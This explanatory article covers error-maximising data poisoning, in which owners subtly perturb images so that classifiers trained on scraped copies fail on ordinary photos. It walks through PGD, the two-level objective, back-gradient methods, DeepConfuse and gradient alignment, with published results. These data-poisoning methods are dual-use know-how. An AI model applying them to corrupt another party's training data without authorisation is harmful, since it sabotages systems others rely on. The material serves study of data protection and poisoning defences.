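# Error-maximising data poisoning as a defence against unauthorised model training

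## What is this kind of data protection, and who uses it against whom?

Error-maximising data poisoning alters images so that people can still view them as usual, but they make poor training data for an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". Before releasing the images, the owner makes a small, computed change to the pixel values of each one. If someone copies the images and trains a classifier on them, it sorts the copies well but ordinary photographs badly. Researchers group this technique with several related ones under the name "unlearnable examples", meaning training data altered so that models trained on it fail on unaltered data.

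The party that alters the images is the protector. The party that copies them and trains on them without permission is the trainer.

### Why alter the image itself

Much of the data for image models comes from scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Site owners can ask scrapers to stay away, usually through robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages a crawler may visit. Patringenaru points out that crawlers have no obligation to follow it. In a UC San Diego survey of 203 visual artists, close to 80% had tried to keep their work out of AI training data, and more than 60% were unfamiliar with robots.txt.

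The photographer Zhang Jingna launched Cara in 2023 as an online platform for artists who did not want their work to feed AI models. It had robots.txt rules, "NoAI" tags and anti-bot measures, but it was still scraped. Cara's own timeline, reported on a Taiwanese news site by 林 (2026) in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, begins on 13 August 2026, when a scraped collection of about 12 million Cara images appeared. Two days later someone else gathered about 9 million image addresses, and on 22 August a further scrape took some 123,000 images along with users' names, locations and posts. The person behind the 13 August collection said it was about 12 terabytes and cost under $10 to make, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026). Nanda (2026), in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, reported that the scrape cost Zhang a few thousand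 dollars in server fees.

That scraper later apologised and deleted the files. The address list stayed up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which said the list contained links, not copies of the works. AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026) quotes a commenter on the forum where the scraper had announced the scrape: "If you can see an image on the internet, bots can see it too." People who protect their data by poisoning it accept that it will be copied and try to make the copy less useful for training.

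Cara is a better example of scraping than of the remedy, because the scrapers meant the images for developers of image generators, while research on error-maximising noise mostly tests it on classifiers. Success against classifiers does not establish success against generators. Artists worried about generators have other tools. Glaze, from the SAND Lab at the University of Chicago, masks an artist's style from generative AI, according to ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. Nightshade, from the same team, alters a picture so that a model trained on it registers something different (nail-polish bottles in place of a fruit salad, in Keke Magazine's example), but it does not protect against imitation of style.

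For classifiers, researchers usually use facial recognition as their example. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) gives as a motive Clearview AI, a company that scrapes photos from social media for facial recognition. The law on this is still in dispute. In *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Burt (2026) reported in October that the company was contesting a fine from the UK's data-protection regulator, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour. Faces are also harder to protect than images of ordinary objects. A recognition system typically learns on one set of people, then discards its final sorting layer and identifies new people by finding the stored photo whose internal representation is closest. Noise that spoils the training of a classifier may not spoil that matching step. *Dataset Security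 for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two tools that target the matching directly: Fawkes, which turned out to be ineffective against real-world systems, and LowKey, which its makers released as a web tool.

### Who the protector is

In the research papers, the protector may be the person in the photograph or an organisation that holds the data. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who uploads a selfie and wants it to be used only as a profile picture. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of an organisation that agrees to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipients to build a good model from it.

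In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, the protector is a social media company. It stores its users' original photos, trains its own models on them, and shows the public only altered versions, so a competitor who scrapes the site gets inferior data. The scheme preserves the company's exclusive access to the photos, though it may also benefit users' privacy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* that the technique could be used for anti-competitive or malicious purposes as well as for privacy.

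A company can alter every image on its site, while an individual controls a few dozen photos in a training set of millions. Much of the published evidence comes from experiments in which the protector altered the whole training set.

### Who knows what

A threat model describes what each side can do and what it knows. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a strict one. The protector can change the training images but does not know the trainer's architecture (the layout of the network), initial weights (the random numbers from which training starts) or training routine, including the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights. The trainer then builds a new model from scratch. The protection is stronger the lower that model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it sorts correctly.

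Security researchers call this a black-box setting. In a grey-box setting, the protector knows the architecture and the optimiser but not the initial weights. It matters which setting a reported result comes from, because a real protector will rarely know what a stranger plans to train.

The trainer has the altered images with their correct labels and, in the basic case, no clean copies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this kind of poisoning "clean-label" because the protector controls the pictures but not how anyone labels them. The trainer may not notice the damage. The obvious check is to test the finished model on a set-aside part of the scraped collection, but those pictures have the same kind of perturbation, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the model will work on ordinary photographs.

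The trainer has an advantage because it acts after the protector. Huang and colleagues assume that the protector cannot modify the data again after release, whereas the trainer can choose its network and training method years later, with the altered images in hand. A dataset published as a list of links, like the one on Hugging Face, gives the protector a slightly better chance to respond, since users must still download the files from the original site and the owner could replace them until they are copied.

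### Why the protector is called the attacker

The field's usual terms treat the data owner as the attacker, because the method grew out of research on attacks. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* refers to a "poisoner", or attacker, and a "victim", which in this use is the company training on scraped photos without permission. NIST classes the same kind of manipulation as an attack and the trainer's countermeasures as "mitigations". Huang and colleagues write from the owner's side and call the owner the "defender". A paper about "defences against poisoning" may therefore be about how to defeat the protection.

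Li and colleagues distinguish protection from sabotage by intent. The two also differ in how much detection matters. A saboteur generally needs to stay hidden, since a victim who notices the poison will remove it. NIST observes that this kind of poisoning is usually detectable, because it lowers the model's performance so much. A protector still succeeds if the trainer detects the altered images and discards them, since the aim was to prevent training on them. Detection is a problem for the protector only if the trainer can then clean the images or train around the noise.

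### What the protector computes

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct category a low probability. The gradient of the loss describes how steeply, and in which direction, the loss changes when each weight in the network changes. The optimiser uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training error is the share of training pictures the model gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among pictures it has never seen. Normally both fall together, but the protector wants training error to fall while test error on clean pictures stays high.

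The same gradient calculation works on pixels. With the weights of a trained network held fixed, one can calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value and adjust the pixels slightly to increase it. The result is an adversarial example, an image that a trained model misclassifies because of a change too small for people to notice. Adversarial examples became known as attacks on trained models at test time, but error-maximising protection puts them in the training set under their original labels.

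The usual way to make one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step computes

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x'_t), y))\big)$$

Here $x'_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct label, $f$ is the network and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original picture.

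The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The common choice is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows a shift of 8 levels, about 3% of the range. If a value starts at 120 and each step raises it by 2 levels, four steps bring it to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. In practice most values finish at the limit, as Fowl and colleagues noted of their own perturbations in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*.

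Error-maximising noise raises the loss on each training picture. Changing the plus sign in the formula to a minus makes the loop produce error-minimising noise, the method Huang and colleagues proposed. This noise lowers the loss on each picture towards zero, so that little seems left to learn from it.

The formula requires a network $f$. The protector does not have the trainer's network, so it uses its own, called the surrogate or crafting model. Feng and colleagues used the phrase "imaginary victim classifier", which fits because the trainer's network may not exist yet.

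A protector can compute a separate perturbation for every image (sample-wise noise) or one for each category, added to all the images in that category (class-wise noise). For CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, that means either 50,000 perturbations or ten. Class-wise noise takes less computation and is easy to apply to new pictures, but Huang and colleagues warn that it is more easily exposed. In face recognition each category is a person, so class-wise noise would put the same pattern on all of somebody's photos.

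Early studies disagreed on whether error-maximising noise can stop a network from learning when the protector applies it sample by sample. Huang and colleagues reported that it cannot, but in the same year *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* reported that it can. In that paper, ResNet-18, a common network, reached 94.56% clean accuracy after training on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 6.25% after training on pictures with sample-wise error-maximising noise. Random guessing would score 10%.

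### Other kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning means manipulating training data to change how the resulting model behaves. NIST classifies it by the attacker's aim. Error-maximising protection is a form of availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, which degrades the model on all inputs. In an early case, attackers sent junk mail full of words that appear in legitimate messages, and spam filters trained on it began to block real mail.

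Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack that makes a speech recogniser misrecognise a particular digit when a particular person says it. This is close to useless as protection, because the trainer still gets a good model. A protector can't just run many targeted attacks at once either, because in some cases misclassifying a single image takes changes to as much as 10% of the training data, as Fowl and colleagues report in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*.

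Backdoor poisoning trains a model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or, in one face-recognition experiment, a pair of sunglasses. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Huang and colleagues reject backdoors as a way to protect data because the model stays accurate on clean inputs.

Older availability attacks on simple models usually changed a small portion of the training data. The kind of protection Feng and colleagues describe may change every image, but it limits the size of each change. It also differs from machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a model already trained on it and so needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

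### What has to hold for it to work

The protector would like to choose the perturbations that make the trainer's finished model as bad as possible, but that model exists only after the trainer has trained it on the perturbed data. This circularity makes the exact problem intractable for neural networks, so the protector uses the surrogate instead. Whether the surrogate is good enough depends on mechanism (why a model that fits the altered but correctly labelled pictures should fail on clean ones), transfer (whether perturbations made on one network still work on another that the protector has never seen) and budget (how large the change must be to protect anything, given that the owner still wants the picture to look good and the trainer can try to undo the change).

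## What does the two-level objective say, and why can it not be solved exactly?

The two-level objective links the pixels the protector controls to the finished model it wants to spoil. With θ for a network's weights, and otherwise the symbols of the PGD formula, it takes the form that Fowl and colleagues give it in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

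$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\underset{\theta}{\operatorname{arg\,min}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

The lower line describes the trainer. The protector adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each of the $n$ training images $x_i$, which have labels $y_i$, and the trainer scrapes the perturbed copies $x_i+\delta_i$. "Arg min" means the weights that make the summed loss smallest. These weights are written θ(δ) because they depend on the perturbations.

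In the upper line, the protector looks for the perturbations that make a network fully trained on the perturbed images do worst on clean ones. δ without a subscript stands for all the perturbations together, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of choices within the budget of at most 8/255 per pixel value. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary images from which the training set came, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

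The perturbations enter the upper line only through θ(δ), since the images there are clean. Changing a pixel can therefore hurt the trainer only by changing the final weights. To calculate the effect of changing one pixel, the protector has to know how that change would affect the whole of training.

The protector cannot average the loss over every ordinary image, so in practice it measures the loss on clean images it has held back. The constraint uses "∈" instead of "=" because many different sets of weights can fit the training images equally well and still behave differently on clean ones. Which set a deep network ends with depends on its initial weights and the order of the training images, neither of which the protector knows.

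### Which problem "maximises training error"?

Papers on this subject work with four optimisation problems that look much alike on the page.

| Problem | Formula | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level objective | $\max_\delta \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta(\delta)),y)$ | The trainer fits them to the perturbed images after release |
| Fixed-surrogate objective | $\max_\delta \sum \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i)$ | They stay at θ*, the result of training on clean images |
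| Error-minimising noise | $\min_\delta \min_\theta \sum \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$ | The protector updates them in alternation with the noise |
| Adversarial training | $\min_\theta \sum \max_{\delta_i} \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$ | The trainer updates them against fresh perturbations |

Only the fixed-surrogate objective literally maximises training error, and the error is that of the protector's surrogate, which finished training before the perturbations were computed. The trainer's own network starts from scratch, and its training loss falls as usual. The two-level objective maximises the error of the trainer's network on clean images.

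In adversarial training, a standard way to make a network resistant to adversarial examples, the trainer computes perturbations for each small batch of images that raise the current network's loss, then updates the weights to lower that loss. The perturbations keep changing with the network, so it learns to classify everything within the budget around each image. As Fowl and colleagues point out, a network trained on a protector's images has to fit only one fixed copy of each. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds another level by describing a min-min-max problem, in which the protector chooses noise that lowers the loss of adversarial training.

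Papers use the term "error-maximising" for different objectives. When Huang and colleagues compare their noise with "error-maximizing" noise, they cite Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, whose method maximises the loss on clean validation data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, instead describe the error-maximising approach as finding perturbations that keep the training loss high even for the best-fitting model. They reason that a model which cannot fit its training data has not taken much information from it. They object that the field's substitutes for the true objective are heuristics without a formal guarantee.

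A two-point example shows how different these problems can be. Suppose the trainer predicts y as θx, fitting the single weight θ to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) by minimising the sum of squared errors. Training on the clean data gives θ = 1 and no error. The protector may change each x by up to 0.5 but cannot change y.

| x values after perturbation | Loss of the fixed surrogate (θ* = 1) | θ the trainer learns | Trainer's loss on the perturbed data | Trainer's loss on the clean data |
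|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (no change) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 and 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.56 |

The two-level objective selects 0.5 and 1.5, the pair that does the most damage on clean data. The fixed-surrogate objective gives four rows the same score, including one in which the trainer still learns the perfect weight. A protector who maximised the trainer's own training loss, using Zhang and colleagues' formulation, would choose that harmless row. Minimising the training loss is also unreliable, because the loss reaches zero both at 0.75 and 1.5, which does real damage, and when the data are unchanged. Adversarial training on the clean points would return θ = 1.

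Image classifiers have millions of weights, so the example doesn't show how large these effects are in practice. It does show that a high surrogate loss doesn't guarantee protection. The fixed-surrogate objective still reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 6.25%, which needs a separate explanation.

### Learners whose training has an exact answer

The two-level problem predates deep learning's dominance, and for simple models researchers could solve the trainer's half exactly. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The optimum of the classifier's training problem satisfies a short list of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

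Their attacker adds one point to the training set. The KKT equations must still hold after that point moves very slightly, so differentiating them gives the resulting shift in the boundary. That shift determines how the loss on held-out data changes. The attacker moves the point slightly in the direction that raises this loss, retrains the classifier, and repeats. The steps have to be small because the derivation is valid only while the same training points remain on the margin.

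In the runs shown, a single such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 training images. The point started as a copy of an ordinary image with its label flipped, whereas a protector doesn't flip labels. As the attack proceeded, the foot of a mislabelled 7 straightened until the digit resembled a 1. The trainer's half of the problem has an exact solution here, but the protector's half still doesn't, because the held-out loss has many peaks and gradient ascent climbs the nearest one.

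Mei and Zhu (2015) put such attacks into one framework in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. They note that two-level problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. When the training problem is convex, with a loss surface shaped like a single bowl, they replace it with its KKT conditions, which leaves an ordinary one-level problem. They do this for support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression.

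One of their examples uses the number of days each year from 1900 to 2000 on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. A straight-line fit slopes downward by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming, and the attacker wants to flatten it. The optimal attack has a closed formula, which depends on how one measures the total size of the changes. If the measure is the sum of squared changes, the attack spreads small edits over the century. If it is the sum of absolute changes, the attack alters only one year, at one end of the record, by roughly 170 days (calculated from the rounded slope). A limit on each change, like the 8/255 pixel budget, rules out the second solution.

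For any smooth training problem solved to its optimum, the same reasoning gives the gradient the protector needs:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}}{d\delta} = -\,(\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}})\,(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$$

The last factor is how the clean loss changes with each weight. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how the slope of the training loss for each weight changes when any weight moves. This inverse determines how far the optimal weights move when those slopes change. The first factor is how much each pixel change alters the slopes.

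This approach is impractical for deep networks because the Hessian is too large to store or invert. For a model with $p$ weights, Muñoz-González and colleagues put the memory at order $p^2$ and the time to invert it at order $p^3$. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, so its Hessian has about 125 trillion entries and would fill about 500 terabytes at four bytes each. The formula also assumes that training has reached its exact optimum and that the Hessian has an inverse, and neural networks generally meet neither condition.

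### Running training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues instead adapted back-gradient optimisation, which other researchers had devised for tuning training settings. It treats training as a finite list of weight updates and applies the chain rule through them, so it doesn't assume that training reaches an exact optimum. They reconstruct the earlier weights from the later ones to avoid storing the weights after every update. For one poisoned image, the procedure runs as follows.

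1. Train the model for a fixed number of steps $T$ on the data, including the current version of the poisoned image. Keep only the final weights.
2. Compute how the loss on clean validation data changes with those final weights. Call this sensitivity $s$.
3. Go back through the steps one at a time. At each step, use $s$ to work out how much the poisoned image contributed, through that update, to the final validation loss, and add the contribution to a running total.
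4. Still at that step, adjust $s$ so that it refers to the weights before the update, then undo the update by adding back the gradient the optimiser had subtracted.
5. When the count reaches the start, the running total is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned image. Move the image a little way along it and return to step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 use second derivatives only in products with a vector. The difference between two ordinary gradients taken at slightly different weights gives this product, so there is no need to build the Hessian. The time grows in proportion to $T$, which can be small (200 steps for a small neural network, 60 for a digit classifier).

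The reversal isn't exact, because the published algorithm doesn't yet have the earlier weights at each step and so adds back the gradient computed at the later ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues regard plain gradient descent with a fixed step as reversible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, say that gradient descent without momentum is not reversible, and that reversal also introduces rounding errors.

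The method worked well on small models. On a spam-filtering task with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data pushed the error up to 30% for two linear classifiers and up to 25% for a neural network with one hidden layer. On ten-digit MNIST, poisoning less than 6% of the training set almost doubled the error of a logistic-regression classifier.

The results on a deep network were much less encouraging. A convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the attacker added ten poisoned images. The network's error rose slightly but not significantly, while logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. Poisoned images made to attack logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

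Fowl and colleagues later summarised this as an admission that the method is ineffective against deep networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues claimed less. They called the experiment a proof of concept, noted that the poison was under 1% of the data, and left a systematic test for later. A protector who alters every image changes over a hundred times as much of the data, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the method can protect data. It is better evidence about how much computation protection would need, because Muñoz-González and colleagues optimised ten images one at a time, in two passes, and a protector has tens of thousands.

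### The price of one exact step on CIFAR-10

Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so the protector has to choose 50,000 × 3,072 = 153.6 million changes for the whole training set. That number is manageable because one backward pass gives the derivatives for all of them together, but the pass has to go through the model's entire training run, which takes a lot of computation.

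Suppose the trainer runs 100 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 128 images. Each epoch takes 391 updates, so training takes about 39,100. ResNet-18's 11.2 million weights occupy about 45 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing them after every update takes roughly 1.75 terabytes, or twice that if the optimiser uses momentum, which keeps a second number for each weight. All of this is needed for a single outer update, which makes one small adjustment to the 153.6 million pixel changes. That update alters the perturbed images, so the trained weights are out of date and training has to start again.

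Fowl and colleagues used 250 PGD steps to attack their fixed surrogate. The same number of outer updates on the true objective would require 250 complete trainings, with almost 10 million weight updates in total, and a backward pass through all the steps of each training. They called the problem intractable for this reason.

The storage half of that argument no longer holds. Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm keeps a few saved states and reruns stretches of training from them to recover any other state the backward pass needs. This requires training to be deterministic, with the data order and all other randomness fixed in advance. By their formula, dividing the 39,100 steps into 34 segments, and subdividing those twice more, would need about 100 saved states, or under 5 gigabytes of weights. In exchange, the protector runs the training about four times per outer update, or about 1,000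 times over 250 updates. That doesn't count the backward pass through the optimiser's own backward passes, which they estimate takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary one. This is a lot of computation but feasible for a small research dataset, while for a photo site with millions of images it would be wildly impractical.

When Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to compute exact gradients through a standard training routine, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation, because a tiny change in the training data could alter the course of training considerably. To get useful gradients, they had to make the routine smoother. Among other changes, they moved a normalisation step ahead of the network's nonlinear operations and divided the final layer's output by ten.

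They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and cut a network's clean accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack of this kind had lowered accuracy by less than one point. When they used the same poisons in an unsmoothed training routine, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so much of the effect remained without the trainer's cooperation. They suggest using the method to stop people training on data without permission, but this experiment is some way from testing that use, because their attacker altered only 2.5% of the data and could change an image to anything within the valid pixel range, with no 8/255 limit.

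Some approximations of the two-level gradient take less computation, and Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) tried several of them on the protector's problem in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*. Their own solver replaces the Hessian with a layer-by-layer approximation that is easy to invert. They computed perturbations for CIFAR-10 using a small convolutional network as surrogate and tested them on ResNet-18, which reached 92.36% accuracy when trained on clean images. Their solver reduced accuracy to 42.33% after 3.8 hours. Two older solvers took longer and reduced it only to 78.23% and 84.92%. Error-minimising noise, which doesn't attempt the two-level objective, reduced it to 32.71% in under half an hour.

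Liao and colleagues accept that optimising the perturbations directly may remain preferable in some large-scale settings. Their result doesn't show that the two-level objective is the wrong target, since every solver they tried only approximates it and stops well short of the optimum. It does explain why most work on protection has used other approaches. Feng and colleagues' DeepConfuse computes its perturbations while the surrogate trains. The later gradient-alignment method and adversarial poisoning both use a fixed, pre-trained surrogate, and adversarial poisoning drops the lower level of the objective.

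All of these methods, even those that use exact gradients, find a local maximum at best. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to find the true maximum in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They write the poisoning, every training step and the final test as one system of constraints and give it to a solver that can prove no better attack exists. Their models are single linear layers, and their training sets hold between 80 and 320 points. In a label-flipping test on 100 points, the solver could prove optimality within an hour only for attacks that flipped fewer than six labels. The proof also holds only for one architecture, one set of initial weights and one data order, all known to the attacker in advance, whereas a protector releasing photographs to strangers knows none of them.

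## How can perturbations be optimised while the surrogate model trains?

A protector who can't trace a pixel's effect through all of training can still trace it through a single weight update. DeepConfuse (Feng et al., 2019) uses this idea. It trains a surrogate on perturbed images and, at each point in training, calculates how the noise affects the next update. It then adjusts the noise so that the update does more harm to accuracy on clean images. The objective still has two levels, but the protector accounts for only one update at a time instead of tens of thousands.

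### DeepConfuse, line by line

DeepConfuse uses a second network, the noise generator $g$, which takes a clean image and outputs a perturbation for it. The protector optimises the generator's weights, written ξ, instead of the 153.6 million individual pixel changes for CIFAR-10. The generator is an encoder-decoder, which compresses the image into a small representation and expands it back to full size. Its final operation is ε·tanh(·), where tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1, so the perturbation always stays within the budget ε and needs no projection step. With ε at 8 colour levels, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a shift of 3.7 levels, and a raw output of 3 becomes a shift of 7.96.

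The algorithm runs as follows, with learning rates $\alpha_f$ for the surrogate and $\alpha_g$ for the generator.

1. Give the generator random weights.
2. Start a trial with a new surrogate, also with random weights, and an empty list.
3. Train the surrogate on perturbed images while the generator stays frozen. Before each update, add the surrogate's current weights $\theta_i$ and the current batch $(x_i, y_i)$ to the list.
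4. Return to the start of the list. For each entry, perturb the batch with the latest version of the generator to get $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + g_\xi(x_i)$, and take one temporary training step from the recorded weights:

$$\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha_f\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),\,y_i)\big|_{\theta=\theta_i}$$

5. Move the generator's weights in the direction that raises the loss of θ′ on clean images, then discard θ′:

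$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \alpha_g \nabla_\xi \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta'),\,y)$$

6. At the end of the list, begin the next trial. Feng and colleagues ran 500.

The images in step 5 are clean, so the generator can affect the loss only through θ′. By the chain rule, the gradient is $-\alpha_f$ times the product of two factors. The first is how the noise changes the training loss's gradient with respect to the weights, and the second is the clean loss's gradient with respect to the weights. The exact gradient for a fully trained model contains the same two factors with the inverse Hessian between them, which DeepConfuse replaces with the constant $\alpha_f$. Liao and colleagues show that one-step methods in general effectively treat the Hessian as the identity matrix, and so ignore how later updates would amplify or undo the change.

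The recorded list is meant to keep training stable. When Feng and colleagues alternated between updating the surrogate and updating the generator, neither network converged. They took the remedy from reinforcement learning, where a separate, occasionally updated copy of a network gives the learner a steady target. Within a trial, the surrogate trains on one fixed version of the noise, as the trainer's network will.

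Storing the surrogate's weights at every step takes a lot of memory, so Feng and colleagues also give a version that doesn't store them. It keeps a second copy of the generator. At each step, the copy learns from the temporary update, while the surrogate trains on data perturbed by the original. At the end of the trial, the copy replaces the original. Given the same batches, the surrogate goes through the same weights in both versions, so they produce the same generator.

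Feng and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times on three datasets. The trainer's network had the same design as the surrogate, a small convolutional network, but started from new random weights.

| Dataset | Budget (share of the pixel range) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training images | Clean accuracy, perturbed training images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% | 10% |
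| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 10% |
| ImageNet, bulbul or jellyfish | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |

The MNIST accuracy is far below chance, so the network has learned to give wrong answers systematically. A small change to step 5 lets the protector choose those answers. The generator lowers the loss for a label the protector has picked, such as the next digit, instead of raising the loss for the correct label. With this change, the network gave the chosen wrong digit 79.7% of the time. However, the MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one, and the digits are simple.

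The 54.2% accuracy on the ImageNet pair is close to guessing, but the test set had only 100 images, and the standard deviation was 11 points, so some of the ten networks must have done considerably better than chance. The CIFAR-10 result is the most useful of the three for a protector, because the perturbation budget is about the usual 8/255. The resulting classifier was poor but still almost three times as accurate as guessing.

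DeepConfuse is slow because each of its 500 trials trains a new surrogate. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, report that it needs five to seven days to perturb CIFAR-10 on a machine with an Nvidia V100, or roughly five to seven GPU-days for 50,000 small images. They attribute this to convergence problems and compare the method to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks also train against each other. They were proposing a faster alternative, which may have influenced their account, but training 500 surrogates would take a lot of computation regardless.

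### Steering the trainer's gradient

In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl and colleagues train the surrogate once, on clean images, and then keep it fixed. They still account for how the perturbations would affect training, by choosing them according to the weight update that would result.

They start from a loss that rewards wrong answers. The ordinary cross-entropy loss for an image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. The reverse cross-entropy is

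$$\mathcal{L}' = -\log(1-p)$$

The reverse loss, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class, is large when the network is confident and right. At $p = 0.99$ the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, is 0.01 and the reverse loss is 4.6, while at $p = 0.1$ they are 2.3 and 0.11. A well-trained network's ordinary loss and its gradient are both close to zero on the training images. The reverse loss has a strong gradient at the same weights, so it gives a clear direction in which the network would get worse.

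The protector computes this gradient once, summed over the clean dataset $S$, and calls it the target gradient. The crafting gradient is the one the trainer would compute, using the ordinary loss on the perturbed images $S+\delta$. The perturbations then minimise

$$\mathcal{A}(\delta,\theta) = 1-\frac{\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}'(S;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S+\delta;\theta)\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}'(S;\theta)\|\ \|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S+\delta;\theta)\|}$$

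The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The alignment loss $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

A first-order approximation shows why this serves the outer objective. Suppose the trainer takes a step of size α down the gradient of the perturbed images. The reverse loss on the clean images then changes by about

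$$-\alpha\,\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}'(S;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S+\delta;\theta)\rangle$$

If the gradients are aligned, their inner product is positive and the reverse loss falls, which means the network gives the correct class a lower probability on clean images. The trainer sees the training loss fall as usual, but each step that lowers it also makes the network worse on these images. Fowl and colleagues want this to happen at every set of weights the network passes through during training, but they optimise for it at only one.

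For CIFAR-10 they train a ResNet-18 surrogate for 40 epochs. They then start from random perturbations and take 240 steps with a signed version of the Adam optimiser, clipping each result to the budget. They randomly shift or flip the images during optimisation, as trainers commonly do, so that the noise doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. They run the whole procedure eight times from different starting points and keep the perturbations with the lowest alignment loss.

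With perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel, the clean accuracy of the trainer's ResNet-18 fell from 93.16% to 36.83%. Random noise with every pixel at the limit only reduced it to 90.52%, so the direction of the changes matters much more than their size. TensorClog, an earlier method designed to make the training gradients vanish, reduced it to 84.24%. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, gradient alignment reduced accuracy from 65.70% to 37.58%. To fit the computation in memory, Fowl and colleagues processed the images in groups of 25,000 and estimated a new target gradient for each group.

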